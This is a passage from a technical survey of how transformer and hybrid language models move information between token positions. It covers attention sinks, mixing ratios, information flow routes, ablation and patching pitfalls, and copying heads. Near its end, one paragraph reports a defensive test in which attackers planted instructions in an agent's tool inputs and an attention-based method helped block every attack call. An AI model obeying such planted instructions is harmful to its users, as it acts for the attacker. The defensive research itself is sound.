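Hybrid models also move information between positions outside their full-attention layers. One design described in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The linear layers keep a recurrent state of fixed size instead of a separate key and value for each earlier token, so whatever they pass on from the earlier text has to fit into that state.

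State-space layers also keep such a running summary. *Sightline* analyzes one type, Mamba2, where the output at position t is a sum of contributions K_ts x_s from the inputs x_s at the current and earlier positions, plus a skip term. Like an attention weight, K_ts depends on how well what position s writes matches what position t reads. But it also contains a decay factor that depends on every token between s and t.

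A token can affect a state-space layer's output in two ways: it can add information that a later position reads, or it can make the layer's summary of earlier tokens fade. For example, if older tokens would contribute 6 to the output at position t, and a token in between halves the summary, their contribution falls to 3, even if position t reads nothing from that token. An attention head has no equivalent for small changes to a token, because both of the token's influences on the head's output are proportional to the weight it receives. A researcher who examined only the attention layers of a hybrid model would miss both kinds of influence in its state-space layers.

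### Heads that attend to their own position

The sum for h_i includes the term A_ii W_O W_V x_i, in which the head reads the same state that its output is added to. This term moves no information between positions. It applies a linear map to the local state, like a small MLP without a nonlinear function. At the first position, this is all any head can do, because the causal mask prevents it from reading later positions.

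In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) found that the output of attention tends to point in much the same direction as the value at the current position. He considers this wasteful, because the skip connection already delivers the current state to the MLP that follows, and harmful, because processing that state competes with gathering context. He modified attention to remove the component of the output along the current position's value, which improved language modelling. The improvement supports his view that heads use capacity on work another component could do. It doesn't show that reading the current position is always useless, since a head can also transform the current state or, as Elhage and colleagues suspected some heads do, delete part of it.

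### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their weight to the first token, often a special marker that means only "beginning of text". An attention sink is a position that attracts attention in this way regardless of its content. Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon while trying to run models efficiently on very long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts their finding that a model that keeps only recent tokens in memory works until the first few tokens are dropped. Its predictions then become drastically worse, but keeping just four initial tokens restores their quality.

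Attention sinks are common in large models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks.

The usual explanation starts from softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is worth reading. If the value at the first token is close to zero, the head can put its spare weight there at no cost. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the mixture is then approximately

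r_t ≈ (1 − A_t0) × (the average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to sum to one)

where A_t0 is the weight on the first token. The sink works like a volume control. With a weight of 0.95 on the first token, the head moves a twentieth of what it would move if it shared all its weight among the other positions.

For this to work, the value at the sink has to be small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that if a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on one position and its output is no longer than δ, then the value at that position has a length of at most

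(δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value, and all lengths refer to the space of the output. If the weight is at least 0.9, the output at most 0.1 and the longest value 1, the sink's value can't exceed 0.22. Trained models fit this picture. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that sink tokens consistently have much smaller values than other tokens. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a model from Google, attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise rests on the first token. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, its value is largest at the apostrophe and smallest at the first token.

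Changing the softmax tests this explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) trained models of up to one billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which does not force the weights to sum to one, and sinks did not form. The survey describes adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights sum to less than one and reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Both results suggest that sinks exist largely because softmax gives a head no other way to do nothing.

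Two papers examine why attention sinks settle on the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found that position encoding had little influence and examined the causal mask instead, which forces the first token to attend only to itself. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* examines what a model gains from sinks and connects them to the averaging that makes the states at different positions alike. When one word in a text was changed, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma 7B if the beginning-of-text marker was missing. Heads that rest on the first token thus seem to keep positions distinct, which skip connections also do.

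Some sinks do move something between positions. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. In early and middle layers, many sinks had values less than a fifth of the normal size. In deeper layers, others had values of normal size and broadcast information by adding nearly the same vector to every position. Setting the first kind's values to zero made little difference to the model, but removing the second kind's contribution did affect it. The attention patterns of the two kinds look the same. *Sightline* proves that for any attention pattern, however much weight it puts on a position, there is a head with that pattern that passes on no change from that position.

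The result for broadcasting does not carry over directly to the first token of a language model. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so a sink can collect information from the whole image and send it back to other positions. The first token of a text can attend only to itself. If it is always the same marker, its value vector is the same for every text, and attending to it can add only that fixed vector, scaled by the attention weight, to a head's output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes such a vector in models that handle several kinds of input, where the sink's value acts as a shared bias on all outputs. Rotating the heads' outputs further towards it improved performance, so even a constant contribution may be useful.

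*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the beginning-of-text marker, which serves as a sink, can badly damage a model trained with it, although many heads that attend mainly to the marker seem to do little and may be safe to remove. Newer designs add a gate that can shut off a head's output, which is meant to make sinks unnecessary. In Fesser and colleagues' vision models, gates eliminated the sinks that moved no information, but increased the number of sinks that broadcast it.

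### A census of 1,024 heads

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured the attention patterns of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B at 102,400 positions in 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 60% of all the attention, under a broad definition that includes the first 64 positions of each passage, newlines, and any position that receives more than 5% of a passage's attention. Their share varied by layer, from 35–39% in layers 0 and 13 to 84% in layer 2.

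The remaining 40% was distributed as follows.

| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current position itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 64 tokens back | 37.2% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and similar tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotes and the like | 5.8% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, or the tokens beside them | 5.9% |

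Oskin argues that distant commas and articles serve the same purpose as sinks, since the heads that attend to them most do not seem to get anything useful from them. If he is right, excluding attention to the current position as well leaves only about 30% of all attention to move content from elsewhere in the text.

Sinks seem to reduce a head's output more often than they silence it. Oskin counts a head as abstaining when at least 90% of its weight is on sinks. The median head abstained at only 3.8% of positions, though a quarter of the heads did so at more than 22.6%. The weight on sinks also serves a purpose. When he took it away from a head and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens, forcing the head to read something irrelevant, the model's predictions suffered more than when he switched the head off, at both of the layers he tested.

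Few heads specialised in one category of attention. Oskin sorted attention into twelve categories, finer than those in the table, and the median head's largest category held only 23% of its non-sink attention. He classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. Labels such as "previous-token head" therefore usually describe a tendency, although merging all the nearby categories into one makes heads look more specialised.

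The census counts attention weights, so it shows where heads read but not what they move. A weight of 0.3 counts the same whether the value vector at that position is tiny or large. The shares may also differ for code, conversation or longer texts. Oskin did test whether the positions that heads attend to help predict the next token. For each of the largest categories, he took the 16 heads most devoted to it and guessed that the next token would be whatever had followed the current token in the text they attended to. For heads that read the current position, the previous token, or 9 to 16 tokens back, adding this guess to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with the model by at most 0.08 percentage points. For 16 heads that read distant content, it raised agreement by about 1.6 points. Most nearby transfers thus seem to build up the current state without repeating what they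 read. A small group of heads in the middle and later layers behaves as copying heads would, though he did not ablate any of them.

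## Measuring how much each route carries and whether it matters

Attention weights alone don't account for the size of the values or for the skip connection. Researchers have developed measures that include both and estimate how much each route adds to a state. These measures don't show whether the output depends on what a route adds. Testing that usually requires changing something inside the model during a run.

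### Attention weights and rollout

The simplest measure treats the average attention weight on each position as that position's share of the new state. If the heads in a layer give position 4 an average weight of 0.3, the measure attributes 30% of the new state to position 4. The current position's share is also just the average weight the heads give it, so the measure ignores whatever the skip connection carries forward.

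Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, added the skip connection as an identity matrix I. They average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix W and set

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

so that half of each state comes from the skip connection and half from attention. Attention rollout then multiplies these matrices through the layers, A_L … A₂ A₁. The entry in row i and column j adds up every route from input token j to position i, each weighted by the product of the shares along it.

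One test of rollout used a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". Blanking out one token at a time showed how much each token affected the answer. In the final layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, while rollout reached 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow, did about as well. On a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, however, no method correlated above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

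The models in these tests had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, rollout is biased toward early tokens. Suppose three positions each attend uniformly to every position the mask allows. After two layers, rollout gives the third position 32% from token 1, 24% from token 2 and 44% from itself, although it attends equally to positions 1 and 2 in each layer. Token 1's share is larger because position 2 also passes on some of token 1's information. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the number of positions that each position can attend to.

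Giving each route a fixed weight of one half is a bigger problem, because the architecture doesn't force the attention output to have the same norm as the state the layer adds it to.

### Mixing ratios

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the actual proportions. An attention layer's output at position i is a sum of vectors A_ij W_O W_V x_j, one for each head and source position. Let c be the sum of those that come from other positions. Let o be the sum of the skip term x_i and whatever the heads read from position i itself. The mixing ratio is

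r = ‖c‖ / (‖c‖ + ‖o‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Layer normalisation fits into the formula without approximation. In a given run, it divides the whole sum by a single number, so one can normalise c and o separately with that same number and add the results.

They applied five versions of the ratio to BERT and RoBERTa, masked language models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The table gives the average share that came from other positions.

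| What the measure counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the skip connection fixed at one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the skip connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Measures of attention alone attribute 84 to 97% of a state to other positions, while the full measure attributes 16 to 19%. This share, the mixing ratio, ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens in BERT-base under the full measure. If the ratio were fixed at 50% in each of BERT-base's 12 layers, only 0.02% of a token's information would remain on the path that never leaves its column. At 18.8%, about 8% would remain.

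Kobayashi and colleagues found several reasons for the low mixing ratio. The value and output matrices shorten a typical vector to an estimated 0.88 times its length in BERT-base and 0.80 times in BERT-large. Heads also put much of their attention weight on short vectors, as with attention sinks. The learned scales in the normalisation step then shrink the attention output further relative to the skip term. In BERT-tiny, the smallest model, the matrices lengthen vectors, and the mixing ratio was 37%, compared with 15% in BERT-large.

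There are two reasons not to apply these percentages to decoders. Most of the words BERT processes are visible, so it can largely preserve them. At hidden words, which it must infer from context, the ratio in the middle and deep layers was 19–30%, compared with 15–20% overall. A decoder has to predict an unseen token at every position, which might require more mixing. On the other hand, BERT normalises the stream itself after every block, which stops it from growing. In modern decoders the stream does grow, so the same attention output becomes a smaller share of it.

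Measurements on recent decoders also support the conclusion that attention weights overstate transfer and that later layers leave the state mostly as it was. Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of layer outputs dropped midway through Llama 3.1 70B, especially sharply for attention. *SinkRouter* (2026) found that heads attending mainly to the beginning-of-text marker wrote much smaller updates than other heads in most layers. Their updates also aligned less with the layer's combined attention output. These measurements do not reproduce the 16–19%, however, because the length of an attention layer's whole output includes what heads read from their own position, which a mixing ratio counts as preserved rather than transferred.

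The shares can also change after attention, because MLPs and normalisation can amplify what came from one position and suppress what came from another, though neither moves information between positions. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) extended the method to MLPs, using gradients to divide the output of the nonlinear function among the source positions. They compared the ranking of contributions before and after each component, scoring 0 for an unchanged ranking and 1 for an unrelated one. In GPT-2, the average change was 0.15 for MLPs and 0.38 for normalisation.

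A more complete measure can be a worse guide to which tokens matter. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) combined each of several measures across the layers of a BERT sentiment classifier and compared the resulting token rankings with a gradient-based one. Raw attention weights had a correlation of −0.11, and adding a fixed half for the skip connection lowered it to −0.24. Vector lengths combined with the actual skip connection reached 0.73. Adding the normalisation after attention, which gives the measure in the table's bottom row, lowered the correlation to −0.21. Also including the normalisation after the MLP raised it to 0.77. The 16–19% may still describe one attention block correctly, but multiplying such shares through the model can give a misleading ranking.

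### A small share can be all that a component reads

In the earlier example, the skip connection carried (0,4,0) forward and the head moved 1.6 into the third entry, giving (0,4,1.6). The two parts have lengths 4 and 1.6, so the transferred share is 1.6 / 5.6, or 29%.

If a neuron in the next MLP reads only the third entry, its whole input comes from the transfer. A neuron that reads only the second entry would receive 4 with or without the transfer, if we ignore normalisation. The mixing ratio is 29% in both cases because it doesn't depend on the weights that later read the state.

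Rescaling changes the ratio without changing the computation. If a learned scale halves the third entry, the transferred share falls to 0.8 / 4.8, or 17%, but a neuron with twice the weight on that entry receives as much from it as before. A low mixing ratio therefore does not show that the model could work without attention.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace a single prediction backwards through the model. Their algorithm has five steps.

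1. Start from the final state at the position that predicts the next token.
2. List the vectors that the last block added together to form this state. For an MLP block, these are the skip term and the MLP's output. For an attention block, they are the skip term and one vector for each head and source position.
3. Calculate the importance of each vector to the sum.
4. Keep the vectors whose importance exceeds a threshold τ.
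5. Move to the states from which the kept vectors came, and repeat until reaching the embeddings.

The importance of a vector z to the sum y depends on how close it is to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / (the proximities of all the vectors, added together)

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For the state (0,4,1.6), ‖y‖₁ is 5.6. The skip term (0,4,0) is 1.6 away, so its proximity is 4. The head's output consisted of 1.4 from position 1 and 0.2 from position 2, and these have proximities of 1.4 and 0.2. The importances are therefore 71% for the skip term, 25% for position 1 and 3.6% for position 2. With τ at 0.04, a value that Ferrando and Voita use in one of their examples, the algorithm keeps position 1 and drops position 2.

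In this example, importance agrees with the mixing ratio, since the two attention terms add up to 29%. The measures differ when one vector partly cancels another. If the skip connection carries 4 in some entry and a head adds −1, the sum is 3. The head's output is 4 away from the sum, so its importance is zero, while the mixing ratio would give it 20%. The algorithm can therefore miss a head that only erases.

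Its main advantage is speed, because it needs only a single run of the model and some arithmetic on the stored states. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method that uses patching. It also needs no second prompt for comparison.

They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier patching experiments had already identified most of the heads on the routes. Some of these heads, which read the previous token, also mattered for comparison prompts with three different names, so they are not specific to this task. The routes also included several heads that patching had not found, which were active on almost every prompt. Patching can miss such heads because it swaps in a head's output from a second prompt, which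 changes nothing if the output is the same on both prompts.

The choice of comparison prompt matters for the same reason. In another task, the model completes a sentence about something that lasted from one year to a later year in the same century. The original patching experiments compared ordinary start years with years ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for the 01 prompts, presumably because the model still has to rule out 00. With start years ending in 00, where any ending would be valid, the heads associated with choosing a larger number became less important. An experimenter who used only the 01 prompts could have underestimated these heads.

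In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of method to compare how models handle English and Chinese. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, they recorded how often each head appeared in the routes for the Mary-and-John task. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, compared with 0.48 between the English version of the task and an unrelated English task. Using path patching, they then found largely the same circuit in both languages. They note that information flow routes tend to produce larger circuits with more generic components, so the method works best as a quick first pass before an intervention.

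The method also holds attention weights constant, so it can show that a head brought "Mary" to the last position but not why the head attended to "Mary". Kamath and colleagues found this gap when they traced Claude 3.5 Haiku with frozen attention patterns. For models that learn how much weight to give each earlier layer's output, the formula would also have to include those weights in the skip term.

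### Direct logit attribution

Because the final state is a sum, one can also measure each part's direct contribution to the answer. Suppose a component adds the vector w at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the rows of the unembedding for the two names. Its direct contribution to the difference between their logits is

(u_Mary − u_John) · w / s

where s is the scale factor of the final normalisation in that run, and we leave out any learned scales. If a component raises "Mary" by 3 and "John" by 1, it contributes 2. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It requires no intervention, and the contributions of all components add up to the model's actual logit difference.

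Direct logit attribution leaves out a component's effects through later components. Suppose the unembedding reads only the second entry of (0,4,1.6), and an MLP reads the 1.6 in the third entry and writes its result to the second. The head then gets a direct contribution of zero, even if the answer depends on what it transferred. Heads in early layers often write information for later components to read in this way.

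### What each intervention tests

| Method | What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets a component's output to zero | Does the model need the component to add anything? |
| Mean ablation | Sets the output to its average over many texts | Does it matter what the component adds on this text in particular? |
| Activation patching | Replaces a state with the one from another run | Does this state carry the difference between the two inputs? |
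| Path patching | Replaces a component's output only where a chosen later component reads it | Does the difference travel along this connection? |
| Attention blocking | Stops heads from reading a chosen position | Does the model need to read that position directly, at these layers? |

Suppose the head in the example adds about 1.5 to the third entry on most texts and 1.6 on this one. Zero ablation removes the 1.6, while mean ablation replaces it with about 1.5, a change of only 0.1. If the output changes under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, later components depend on the head's usual contribution and not on anything specific to this text.

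Csordás and colleagues used a form of mean ablation to find out through how many layers a model needs each token. They replaced the entire state at one position and one layer with an average state and left the other positions alone. The answer changes only if some later head still has to read that position. On a basic maths question in Llama 3.1 8B, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacing states in the second half had little effect. The results were less clear on a question that required two steps of reasoning, but the second half again contributed little. These results come from individual prompts, though they fit the drop in attention's contribution that the same team measured in Llama 3.1 70B.

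Activation patching can run in either direction. Suppose that two heads both bring "Mary" to the last position, and that either one is enough for the right answer. If a researcher patches one head's output from a run with a different name into the normal run, the model still answers "Mary". The head looks unimportant, but this result only shows that it isn't necessary. If the researcher instead patches that head's normal output into the other run, the model may switch to "Mary", which would show that the head is sufficient.

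Path patching tests a single connection, such as the one from head A to head B. The researcher replaces A's output with its output from the other run, but only in B's input. Every other component gets the original. Zhang and colleagues describe how repeating the procedure backwards from the logits can uncover a whole circuit. They add that the result depends heavily on the pair of prompts, and that some comparisons between languages have no suitable pair.

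One can block attention to a position before or after the softmax, and the results differ. The head in the example gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to values of 2, 1 and 0. Setting the first weight to zero after the softmax leaves the others at 0.2 and 0.1, and the head's output drops from 1.6 to 0.2. Setting the first position's score to minus infinity before the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one, so they become 0.67 and 0.33, and the output is 0.67.

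Zeroing an attention weight after the softmax removes only what the head moved from that position, which is why He and colleagues used this method on Qwen3-8B. Blocking the position before the softmax tests what the head would do if it could not read that position, which includes reading more from elsewhere. The difference is largest for an attention sink. If a sink has a weight of 0.95, blocking it before the softmax multiplies everything else the head moves by 20, while zeroing its weight afterwards changes almost nothing.

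### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Suppose that a component always adds between 9 and 11 to some entry. Later components have adapted to that range, and zero ablation gives them an input about 10 lower than usual. The damage may then come from the unusual input rather than from lost information. Mean ablation moves the entry by 1 at most, but it can also create unusual states. If another component writes +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its average may be 0, a value it never writes in a normal run. Patching uses an output from a real run but combines it with states from a different text, and the combination may be one that no text would produce.

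A second problem is that later components can compensate for a removed one, which makes it look less important than it is. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the logit of the right answer, but when a researcher removes it, a later component contributes 2 more than usual. The logit then falls by only 1. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation after removing whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could teach a model to compensate.

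Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads in several families of models, using general text instead of prompts for one task. Later components usually restored only part of the head's contribution but sometimes restored more than was lost, and the amount varied greatly between prompts. Part of this repair comes from normalisation, which scales up what remains when removing a head makes the state shorter. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to 30% of a head's direct contribution. In other cases, components change what they do, as the "backup name mover" heads in GPT-2 small do.

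Researchers can address this by measuring direct and total effects separately. In the example, direct logit attribution gives 3 and ablation gives 1, so compensation accounts for the difference of 2. Researchers can also hold later components at their original outputs during the ablation, so that they cannot compensate. They can use the direct effect to describe what the head does in a normal run and the total effect to predict what happens to a model without it.

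Removing part of the prompt fails in a similar way if the same content appears elsewhere. *Sightline* tested this with values, such as names or quotations, that a program had inserted into a prompt. It scored each method on how reliably it ranked a value the model used above an unused one, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The removal method scored between 92.9 and 96.6 when the value appeared once, but between 54.0 and 68.8 after two more copies were added, because removing one copy left the others in place.

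Patching only one direction of a state can also cause the opposite error, making the direction look like a cause when it isn't one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a small network to show how. The network's state has three entries, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The first entry varies with the input but isn't used to compute the output, while the second is used but is always zero.

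A run with x = 1 has the state (1,0,1), and a run with x = 3 has the state (3,0,3). Patching the diagonal direction between the first two entries from the second run into the first changes the state to (2,1,1) and the output to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the patch had transferred x. But the normal computation runs through the third entry, which the patch did not touch. The difference between the runs in the first entry made the patch change the second entry, a dormant direction that the network never uses. Patching the first or the second entry separately would leave the output at 1 and reveal the problem.

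Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in real language models, including on the Mary-and-John task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the diagnosis in a published reply. They argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it also rules out explanations Makelov and colleagues accept, and that the practical cases result from how that team trained and evaluated its patches. Both arguments concern patches to directions that a researcher has searched for. Patching a component's full output is less prone to the problem because it inserts only values the component actually produced. In the small network, replacing the entire state with (3,0,3) gives an output of 3 through the third entry.

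### Predicting use from attention

*Sightline* uses labelled examples to learn which attention patterns occur when a piece of the prompt is in use, rather than interpreting attention weights directly. It applies this method to software security. Programs often insert values from several sources into a prompt, and a program that acts on the output must track which of them influenced it.

The method runs the model once over the prompt and its recorded output. For each head, it measures the average and maximum attention that the output positions give to a value, and the share of the head's attention to the prompt that the value receives. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a score. The regression was trained on cases that three large language models from different companies had labelled for whether each output reflected each value.

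The main test used prompts from 2,103 groups of related software repositories that were not in the training data. The score was the average of the F1 scores for used and unused values. A method that reports every value as used would score about 47. *Sightline* scored 84.1 to 86.7 on three transformers and 81.1 on a hybrid model. The best alternative on the transformers, which replaces a value with a different one and measures the effect, scored 79.6 to 80.5. In the test with three copies of a value, *Sightline* ranked values almost perfectly, scoring 99.0 to 100.

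*Sightline* also kept working when the model was nearly certain of its output. Gradients shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen token, even if a different value would have changed the answer. Measuring a value's effect by removing it fails if the output stays likely without it. If the output's probability is at least 0.999 both with and without the value, the log-probability can change by no more than about 0.001. On the most confident fifth of outputs, a method based on a related measure of sensitivity scored 62.5 to 75.3 for ranking, while *Sightline* scored 90.9 to 96.0.

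A good ranking does not provide a cutoff between used and unused values, so the researchers calibrated one. They drew one used value from each of 1,000 groups of repositories and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, with a target of missing 1% of the values in use. If new prompts resemble the calibration set, this guarantees an average miss rate of at most 1% over many prompts, but it does not guarantee that any single verdict is correct. At this setting, *Sightline* correctly discarded 43.9 to 65.6% of the unused values, compared with 22.4 to 37.7% for the best alternative for each model.

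The classifier's success depends on treating each head separately. Averaging the heads in each layer lowered its performance by 6.6 to 13.7 points. The ranking also got worse when the classifier was not allowed to lower a value's score as attention to it increased, which suggests that in some heads, attention to a value is evidence that the model is not using it. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it moves, as Kobayashi and colleagues recommend, did not improve accuracy on Qwen3-8B. A classifier with a separate coefficient for every head may already learn which heads move short vectors.

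In theory, a head can depend on a value it gives almost no weight, but this did not happen in practice. On Qwen3-8B, each of the 11,746 values in use received at least 1% of the attention of at least 11 heads. In a test that required no judgement from a language model, the method also detected all 476 cases in which the output repeated a unique value the researchers had planted.

In another test, an agent based on Qwen3-8B called software tools while attackers tried to plant instructions in its inputs. A cautious security system marks every tool call as influenced by every input. With a target miss rate of 5%, *Sightline* removed half of the unnecessary marks. A policy using the remaining marks blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

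These results have two main weaknesses. Language models wrote the inserted values from the surrounding code, because real ones were not available at that scale. The accuracy scores also measure agreement with the labels, on which the three labelling models agreed well but not perfectly. In addition, the classifier does not identify which heads are responsible for an output. A head that does not move values itself, but tends to attend to the same ones as the heads that do, would also help the classifier predict which values the model uses.

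## When an attention head counts as copying

Whether a head copies depends on what its output does to the logits. In a model with one layer of heads and no MLPs, the weights alone are enough to work this out. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices that a token passes through on its way from the embedding, through the head, to the logits:

M = W_U W_OV W_E, where W_OV = W_O W_V

M is the head's full OV circuit. It has a column for each token the head could attend to and a row for each possible next token. If the head puts all its weight on "cat", the "cat" column lists what it adds to every logit, leaving normalisation aside. With a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.3 times those numbers. The head copies "cat" if the entry in the "cat" column and "cat" row is positive, because attending to "cat" then raises the logit of "cat".

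A positive entry does not guarantee that "cat" becomes more likely. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a head that adds 2 to the logit for "cat" and 3 to the logit for every other token makes "cat" less likely.

M also doesn't show whether the head ever attends to "cat", which depends on the QK circuit. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, the copying heads attended mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next, so they repeated a word only where it fitted.

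### Three tests

M can have billions of entries, so researchers need a way to summarise it. The simplest is to count the positive entries on the diagonal, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. A stricter test counts the tokens that raise their own logit more than any other. Elhage and colleagues also suggest counting a token if its own logit is among the few it raises most, since the same word with a capital letter or a leading space is a different token.

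They relied mainly on a third test, which uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens v for which Mv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, feeding this mixture through the head raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. Most eigenvectors have positive and negative entries. One might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones, so that plural words raise each other's logits and lower those of singular words. A random matrix tends to have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones, so a head is unlikely to have mostly positive eigenvalues by chance.

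The eigenvalues also take little compute to find. If a head's value vectors have 64 entries, M has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and they are the same as those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O.

In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were "significantly copying" by this test, which matched what they saw when they read the entries of M directly. But they warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. This can happen even with a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B.

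| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit of A | −1 | −3 |
| Change in the logit of B | 2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, so they are 1 and 2. Both are positive, yet attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2.

The matrix has two eigenvectors: (3, −2), which it leaves unchanged, and (1, −1), which it doubles. The token A is the vector (1, 0), which equals (3, −2) − 2 × (1, −1). The matrix doubles only the part being subtracted, so the result is (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2). Positive eigenvalues can give a negative diagonal entry here because the two eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction. If they were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee a positive diagonal.

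The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, partly because the results of the other tests agreed with this one in their models, but they do not consider any of the tests a fully robust definition.

### Gender, successors and split words

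The tests can also give different results for heads that do something related to copying. The table shows a simplified M for each of four kinds of head, along with the results of all three tests.

| Simplified head | Eigenvalues | Diagonal | Tokens that raise themselves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies two tokens exactly, adding 1 to each | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Moves gender among "he", "him", "she" and "her", adding 1 to the same gender and −1 to the other | 4, 0, 0, 0 | all 1 | 4 of 4, each tied with one other |
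| Maps each day of the week to the next, adding 1 | 1, and six complex numbers that sum to −1 | all 0 | 0 of 7 |
| Lowers the logit of the attended token by 1, for two tokens | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 of 2 |

In models slightly larger than their one-layer ones, Elhage and colleagues observed heads that pick up some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. The simplified version passes every test apart from the ties, although attending to "he" raises "him" as much as "he". Such a head copies gender but not tokens, so whether it counts as copying depends on which content is meant.

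A head that maps each item in a sequence to the next, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", is called a successor head. Its effect depends on which token it attends to, so it transfers information about that token without copying it. The diagonal shows this clearly, but the eigenvalues are harder to interpret. They are all zero if the sequence does not wrap around, as with the numbers from one to ten.

One can use M to look for other relations in the same way. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, one would read the entry in the "Paris" row and "France" column, then do the same for a list of other countries. This method finds only relations that someone has thought to list.

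Many transfers don't involve repetition. In one example from Elhage and colleagues, a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind", as in "keep in mind". If the same head also raises "bay" for "keep at bay", it must raise "bay" after "keep in" and "mind" after "keep at", because attending to "keep" raises the same tokens wherever the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in the weights.

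Words that the tokenizer sometimes splits are a borderline case. At the fragment "R", some heads in these models attended back to the single token for "Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph". "Ralph" and "alph" are different vocabulary entries, so the diagonal misses this. But the head still copies the content, because it helps the model write the same name again.

### Heads that suppress copies

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, a head in GPT-2 small that does the opposite of copying. The name means layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

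GPT-2 small has MLPs and many layers, so a head in layer 10 doesn't receive bare token embeddings. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced W_E in the OV circuit with what they call the effective embedding, which is the output of the first MLP computed for each token separately. They chose it partly because the original embedding has little effect on the model's performance after the first MLP. When they subtracted it from the residual stream at that point, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

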